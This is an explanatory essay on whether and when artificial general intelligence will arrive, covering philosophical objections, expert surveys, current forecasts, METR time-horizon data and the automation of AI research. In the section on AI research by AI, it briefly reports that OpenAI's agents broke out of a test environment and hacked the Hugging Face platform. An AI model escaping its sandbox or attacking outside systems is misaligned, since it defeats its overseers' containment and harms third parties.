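Step 3 is the weak one. A mathematician can see that the formula is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. It may be possible to know this about a simple system, but nobody could check a system as complicated as all of a person's mathematical reasoning. The mathematician can prove only that *if* the system is consistent, the formula is true, and the system can prove that too.

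People also make mistakes. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that seemed evident to him, but Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that Turing and other specialists worried about arguments that assume human infallibility. Without that assumption, nobody has shown that people escape the limits that apply to machines. None of the usual definitions of AGI requires a system to prove Gödel formulas, and the limit hasn't stopped AI from solving open problems in mathematics.

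### The Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a locked room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers that they can't tell from a native speaker's, though he doesn't know any Chinese. A computer also only manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

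A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still argue about this, but the outcome matters little for most definitions of AGI, because the story assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. Even if Searle is right that a machine could perform perfectly without having a mind, his argument gives no reason to doubt that someone could build it.

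### Learning human behaviour from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a form of computation but argue that building a human-like machine from data would require an impossible amount of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to behave like a human somewhat more often than it would by chance.

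Van Rooij and colleagues say that even this is intractable. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case of it would also yield fast methods for many other problems, and most computer scientists believe those have none. They grant that AGI is possible in principle, but quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are too. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind.

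Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The proof starts from another problem already known to be intractable. The problem is to decide, from examples with yes-or-no labels, whether some short, fast program predicts every label or whether no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If Dr. Ingenia's method always worked, it would solve this problem too. The gap is that the examples in this problem can come from any process that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its output as encryption does. Human behaviour is far more orderly, as when people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

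Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that no program could learn to classify the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection, although programs do this well. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Someone might repair the proof by showing that part of human behaviour is as hard to predict as encryption, since people can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the written steps, learning becomes easier, and if they don't, the problem becomes artificial. Nobody can predict a message that a person has encrypted with a secret key, but an AI doesn't have to do that to be as intelligent as the person. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that AGI is unlearnable, not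 to have proved that it is learnable.

Their theorem is also about imitating people, whereas most definitions of AGI require only performing as well as people do. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess without playing like him.

### A world that keeps changing

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith argued again that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say that people and their surroundings are complex systems that keep changing, so no sample of past behaviour represents what comes next. Such systems are called *non-ergodic*. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the term with a gamble in which the average over a group is a poor guide to what happens to one player over time. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average across many players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a player who starts with $100,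 wins once and loses once has $90, and almost everyone who keeps playing ends up with next to nothing.

Machine learning normally assumes that a system will face the same kind of data in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith are right that when this assumption fails, good results in training don't guarantee good results in use. But success is still possible without a guarantee, just as people manage even though the past they learn from doesn't guarantee the future.

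Landgrebe and Smith would reply that people manage because they are complex systems themselves, which no one can model adequately. They reject copying a brain by simulating its physics, since that would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. This is a good objection to particle-by-particle simulation, but leading developers aren't trying to do that, and an AI doesn't have to model the brain to do what a brain does.

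They also dismiss high benchmark scores as evidence of general ability. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, and also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers raise a model's score above its real ability, although some of the flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions. The criticism is fair for tests whose answers have been public for years. But memorisation can't explain AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics, because nobody had an answer for it to memorise.

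### Forecasts that failed

While Dreyfus and Lucas argued that machines would never think, some of the field's founders predicted that they soon would. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had attended the Dartmouth summer project, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him.

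These failures damaged the whole field. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain cut its funding. Another slump followed in the late 1980s. Many researchers were still keeping quiet about their AGI projects when Goertzel held his 2006 workshop. The missed deadlines made anyone who offered a new date look naive, although they weren't evidence about whether AGI is possible.

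Most researchers had never been as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an early-1970s poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Only 1 per cent chose ten years, while 25 per cent chose more than fifty. At a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project, 41 per cent of those who voted thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought it would take more than fifty years.

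### The surveys

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

Respondents could also answer "never". For a 10 per cent chance, 1.2 per cent did so, rising to 4.1 per cent for a 50 per cent chance and 16.5 per cent for a 90 per cent chance. Someone who expected the odds never to rise above 80 per cent would answer "never" for the 90 per cent chance without thinking such a machine impossible. The 1.2 per cent, which was two people, is a closer measure of firm disbelief. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians. Counting them as infinitely late would have left the median date for a 90 per cent chance at 2075 or moved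 it later.

The two groups answered different questions, so the fall from 41 per cent to 4 per cent does not reliably measure a decline in scepticism. The 2006 question was about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which some voters may have taken to include feelings. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most jobs, which is a lower bar. Their respondents were also a different set of people. Of the 170 who answered, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, and people who attend such conferences are likely to think AGI is possible.

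The research group AI Impacts later ran larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 researchers, about 15 per cent of those invited, took part in the 2023 survey. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence was much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, because machines had to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

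| Survey | 50 per cent chance for all tasks | Years away | 50 per cent chance for all occupations | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent, so these dates aren't medians.

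Expectations hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey in which people who had also answered in 2016 even pushed their date back from 2062 to 2076. Then, between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the expected date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier.

Old forecasts have a reputation for always putting AGI about 15 to 25 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), calls this "moving horizon" bias but notes that the evidence comes from a small set of predictions. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit that pattern, because the expected wait until AI can do all tasks fell from 45 years to 24.

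### All tasks or all occupations

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation too. The date experts forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2023 survey, however, the forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. A journalist could have reported either year as the date when experts expect machines to overtake people.

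Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but they mention two differences in the questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific hard jobs probably makes people more cautious, because they can easily imagine a machine doing "tasks" without picturing any of the hard ones.

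AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers and showing how much individuals' answers differ. That would be fairer than quoting only the earlier date, although a combined date would still average two answers that can't both be right.

### Doubts about the method

Researchers can believe AGI is possible and still doubt that anyone is building it the right way. The AAAI report drew on 24 experienced researchers and a survey of 475 others, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

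Landgrebe and Smith would agree with that answer, but so could someone who expected a new method to produce AGI in ten years. The 76 per cent would also be hard to prove wrong, because developers have kept adding new training methods and software to their models while making them larger. If one of those systems became AGI, sceptics could say that it had needed more than scaling, and optimists could say that it had still come from the current approach.

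A newer survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives separate forecasts for whether AGI will arrive and when. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a date of 2047.

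The experts' date of 2050 has an even chance only if the panel eventually agrees that AGI exists. They gave that agreement an 80 per cent chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. On the same condition, they gave a 75 per cent chance by 2065, which makes the overall chance by then about 60 per cent. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent somewhere between those years. These figures are approximate because they multiply medians from separate questions. The remaining 20 per cent isn't all doubt about machines, since a panellist might be sure that AGI will exist and still expect colleagues to argue about whether it counts.

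### Why the question changed

The simplest explanation is that AI did things that people had doubted it could do. The timing fits, because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI has also continued to surprise forecasters. The 2026 panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

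But new abilities alone can't explain the pattern. AlphaGo's victories and the early language models came before the 2022 survey, yet the date for all tasks had hardly moved. ChatGPT may have mattered partly because researchers and everyone they knew could try it for themselves. Respondents in the later surveys brought the date for all tasks forward, but they put 15 of the 18 specific milestones that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 later than the original group had. They also got the order wrong, expecting AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics.

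People who predict AI test results well can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups may disagree about how much a test score shows, even when they predict the same score.

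Money is another reason to ask "when". A company that spends billions on data centres has to tell investors roughly when they will pay off, and a government deciding whether to retrain workers needs to know how long it has. Spending can also bring the date closer by buying the computing power to train better models. This explains why executives and officials talk about dates more than philosophers did. It explains the surveys less well, since most respondents had no investors to persuade, and pollsters were asking computer scientists for dates in the early 1970s, when little money was at stake.

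Looser definitions have made AGI seem closer in some cases. Altman's 2025 description of AGI requires much less than OpenAI's Charter does. Sarma and colleagues report that the typical forecast on Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They note that such sites need checkable conditions, which tend to be narrower and easier to meet than "AGI" in general. That helps explain why Metaculus gives earlier dates than the surveys. It doesn't explain the 13-year shift that Grace and colleagues found, because they used the same definition both times, and it was stricter than the one Müller and Bostrom had used a decade earlier.

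Asking when AGI will come also assumes that it will. Grace and colleagues asked some people how many years it would take for there to be a given probability that machines could do every task, and others how probable this was within a given number of years. Someone who doubts it will ever happen can answer "0 per cent" to the second question but has to name a number of years for the first. In 2023, the first group's forecast reached an even chance in 17 years and the second group's in 34. The assumption built into the first question may explain part of that difference, but it doesn't explain the change since 2022, because even 34 years was sooner than the combined forecast in the earlier survey.

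The same assumption is built into the mathematics. Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a curve whose total probability always climbs to 100 per cent. A researcher who saw a 30 per cent chance that machines would never do every task would therefore appear in the results as certain that they eventually would, though perhaps not for a very long time.

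## Whether AGI is here, near or far off

The latest large survey of experts closed in May 2026. Since then, some experts have said that AGI arrived years ago, others that it will probably arrive in 2027 or 2028, and still others that it is impossible. They don't all define AGI the same way, but they also disagree about what AI can do and how quickly it is improving, and evidence could settle much of that.

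### Already here

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC had little computing power by later standards, but people could program it for almost any calculation, so it now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the first large language models as the first examples of AGI. Those models made many mistakes, but they could discuss any topic, work in many languages and attempt tasks that nobody had trained them to do. On this view, the models released since then are improved versions of AGI.

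Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026. According to Musser, he argues that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can acquire much broader abilities. This isn't true of people, since someone can lose language through brain damage and still play chess or compose music. But a language model has no clean separation between language and reasoning, and it can call on other software where it is weak.

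Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) made a similar case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*. They argue that critics demand things of machines that they would never demand of each other, such as being an expert in everything and never making mistakes. They also argue that a machine shouldn't need a body to count as intelligent, because Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. AI has also done well at Turing's game. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, interrogators exchanged messages with a person and an AI for five minutes. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, interrogators took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

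After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived", according to Information Age. The research and consulting firm Forrester made the same claim in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which judges that Astra only just meets two of Forrester's three criteria.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that people who say AGI has arrived are mistaking high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, worries that if people hear AGI is already here while life stays much the same, they may conclude that AGI is no big deal and stop preparing for systems that really can do almost everything.

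Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that language models are general, but they set almost no minimum level of performance. A 2023 chatbot that invented court cases for a lawyer would qualify as AGI, so AGI in this sense could arrive without replacing any lawyers.

### Within a few years

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis said he expected AGI in two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*). *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) traces the forecast to an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* and adds that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. According to Todd, Hassabis had said earlier that year that AGI could arrive in five years. His estimate moved from about 2031 to 2028 or 2029.

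In November, his colleague Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, provisionally 65 per cent (Digg, 2026). Legg's earlier date is compatible with Hassabis's forecast because minimal AGI only has to match a typical person, while Hassabis also requires the abilities of the greatest scientists.

The most detailed case for an early date comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the AI Futures Project. They forecast two milestones:

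- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely only on its AI researchers than have the best human team in the world without any AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

In November 2026, all the group's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

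They had changed their minds quickly. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI.

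Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods of forecasting, such as extending recent trends in a straight line and rerunning their own model of AI progress. The results ranged from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate and others rely on Anthropic's own figures. The February date comes from only the model runs that matched METR's estimate. Even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November, so something unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high, in which case the new dates are too early.

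### A decade or more, or not by present methods

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later than his chief executive expects AGI. In a conversation with Kokotajlo published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a median date of 2040. He doubts that AI can improve itself very far with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. He still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on the Steam store and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

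Others don't give a date but think something essential is missing. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. He said it would be more compact than a person and would learn better despite having read far less. Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is mathematically impossible, repeated their argument in October.

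Two Australian experts responded to OpenAI's claim that "the AGI era" had begun. Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He seems to be right, because Astra's successor still gets some easy questions about pictures wrong. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected instead that there was no stable definition to judge Astra against, and called this "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". The lack of a stable definition is a reason to reject OpenAI's claim, but it is equally a reason to reject a confident claim that AGI is far away.

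In a September article, *「超知能」近づく？*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender reject the idea that superintelligence is near. They argue that the summer's hacking incidents mostly revealed poor security, and that AI's results in mathematics were less novel than they looked.

The dated forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | What will happen | Forecast |
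|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI does the cognitive things that people can typically do | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Self-improvement makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
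| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their reputations suggest. According to Patel, both think even a 20 per cent chance is enough for society to need a plan.

Recent results support the people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the results of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had been much too cautious, and AI experts somewhat too cautious. Only the heads of AI companies had generally been too optimistic, and only slightly. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

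Most of those forecasts were about benchmarks and company revenue. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Their record is therefore a good reason to expect AI to soon pass whatever tests people write for it, but a weaker reason to expect it to soon do everyone's job.

### Hard problems and ordinary ones

AI's most surprising results in 2026 were in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about pairs of points exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. According to Live Science (2026), about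 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November.

Hardly anyone expected this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself had given it only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. This was partly because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but the gap turned out to be small in mathematics.

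A person who could solve the Navier–Stokes problem could presumably learn to edit videos or run an office, and AI models can do a much wider range of tasks than a chess engine.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He still calls it a narrow intelligence, though one that does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. He thinks AI is currently worse than people at almost everything, and that its successes come in areas where there are plenty of ways to check the answer.

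The Navier–Stokes proof shows how much automatic checking helps. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Most of their ideas could fail without harm, because a computer can reject a bad proof. A video editor can't ask a client to review 10,000 versions to find one that works. Developers can also train a model on mathematics by automatically rewarding each correct answer, but they have no automatic way to tell whether a film is moving.

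The proofs therefore show that AI can reason extremely well, but they are weak evidence about work that nobody can check automatically. To help settle how far the skill carries over, a developer could train a copy of a model further on mathematics alone, then compare it with the original on video editing, negotiation and planning. If the extra training made the model noticeably better at those tasks, success in mathematics would be a sign of general ability. If the model improved only in mathematics and programming, Patel's description would be right.

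### Long, messy work

METR measures how long a task AI can finish. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. The length is how long a human expert takes, not how long the AI takes. METR has models attempt many tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to their results. The curve has roughly this form:

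chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1.

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 4.4 hours |
| 99% | 24 minutes |

A model with a horizon of a week might therefore be reliable enough to leave alone for less than half an hour.

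The horizon has grown very quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR published its latest update a year later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a year by around the middle of 2028.

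The comparison between the two years isn't exact, because METR added much longer tasks to the test, and some of their lengths are estimates. Equal increases on the chart also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive but doesn't undermine the recent part.

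The more serious problem is that most of these tasks have clear goals and automatic checks. METR has found that models do worse when people judge their work as a whole, so the November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

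OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents evidence from real work. An AI classified the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July, and estimated how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

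Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, whatever the overall success rate was. If 70 per cent succeeded, less than 35 per cent succeeded unaided. That is far from a horizon of a working week. Some of the difference is due to the models, since the data end before GPT-6 Astra's release. The researchers may have stepped in when they didn't need to. OpenAI also left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which were probably among the messiest.

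Later data support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's time horizons. At an 80 per cent success rate, the METR-based estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

Those gaps are large, but a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows 33-fold in about 18 months and 41-fold in about 19. If horizons for real work are growing as fast as METR's, they are only about a year and a half behind. If they are growing more slowly, the gap will keep widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October, but four months is too short a period to settle which is happening. The growth rate matters more to the date of AGI than the size of the gap.

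The best test would use real jobs that last a month or more, with missing information, clients who change their minds, and no human help. Testers would record every point where an agent got stuck. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index come closest, but they don't include contact with the client.

### AI research by AI

Forecasts that AGI is near depend heavily on whether AI can do AI research, because an AI that could might quickly overcome its other weaknesses. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research division was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI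 charges customers.

These figures measure activity, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them. An agent can spend a whole day on a bad idea. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still chose research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

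In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rise is more informative than the exact level, provided the ratings didn't become more favourable to Claude over that period.

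A large share of automated work needn't produce a large increase in speed. If AI does a share *p* of a fixed list of tasks *s* times as fast as people do, and the other tasks take as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI's share of the work, *p*, is 26 per cent, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast even if AI did that share instantly. To reach a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least 90 per cent of the work. OpenAI likewise says the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks.

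METR's central estimate is that progress at Anthropic is running at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR guessed that AI caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. That fits with the 26 per cent estimate if AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead. Even if Claude did its share instantly, people would have to do the remaining 74 per cent about a quarter faster than before to reach a 1.7-fold speed-up.

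Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Since this report moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than anything else did, the strongest argument for AGI in 2027 depends largely on evidence the public can't see.

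A small experiment provides more open evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison between the models. But a script's running time is very easy to measure, so the result may not apply to work that is harder to measure, such as deciding what to study.

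One of the main disagreements is whether AI research as a whole is easy to check. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks much of it is. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Breakthroughs also tend to spread. For example, developers first used reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming, then found them useful in many other fields. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replies that choosing a good measure is most of the problem, because a model can learn to score well on a bad one.

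METR's November results support Wu, because the models failed to design a useful test. People can still supply the measures while AI does the rest, which would speed up research without replacing the researchers. That would fall short of the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues forecast.

Erdil's doubt is about what happens after automation. He puts the chance of a *software-only singularity* over three years at 10 to 20 per cent. In this scenario, AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use the same chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the search for the next. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. They disagree about whether, in Good's argument, research speeds up faster than it gets harder. An AI company could test this by giving successive models the same computing power for research and measuring how much each one improved the next. Kokotajlo would probably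 be right if the gains grew, and Erdil if they shrank.

Safety problems could also slow progress. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks. Later security restrictions cut the computing power for this training on Astra-class models by 59 per cent in a week. But OpenAI's researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the reduction. Restrictions on a single model may therefore delay AI research much less than they delay that model.

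### Originality, bodies and learning

Some people wouldn't call even a very capable system AGI if it lacked creativity, a body or the ability to keep learning. Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, judged it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In October, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a surprisingly fast method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT. The method refuted a hypothesis on which computer scientists had based many other results.

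Gebru and Bender's complaint about novelty applies to some results more than others. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its approach to the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing about unpublished human work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But human mathematicians also build on each other's methods, and they had failed for decades to solve many of the problems AI has solved. AI is original in the sense that it can solve problems nobody has solved before, but METR's tests suggest that it is still well behind people at choosing problems worth solving.

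Physical ability counts toward AGI only under some definitions. Robots that can fold laundry would bring AI closer to the definition in OpenAI's Charter but not to Legg's minimal AGI. No experiment can settle whether physical work should count, so forecasters have to say whether they include it.

Continual learning is different because it affects what a system can do under almost any definition of AGI. Patel has long argued that the lack of it limits how useful AI is at work. Kokotajlo expects such limits, including models' need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear soon after AI automates AI research. If he's right, they may delay AGI very little, but they could delay it a lot if AI needs continual learning before it can do good research. A research agent that improved over several months without its developers retraining it would be strong evidence for the earlier date.

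### The definitions applied

The verdicts below are for the best systems of December 2026.

| Definition | Met? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: succeeds at the imitation game | Yes | Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. |
| Gubrud: usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | No | Robots still can't do most manual work reliably. |
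| Goertzel and Pennachin: self-understanding, self-control and learning to solve new kinds of problem | Partly | Models can master unfamiliar games, but nobody has set a standard for the other requirements. |
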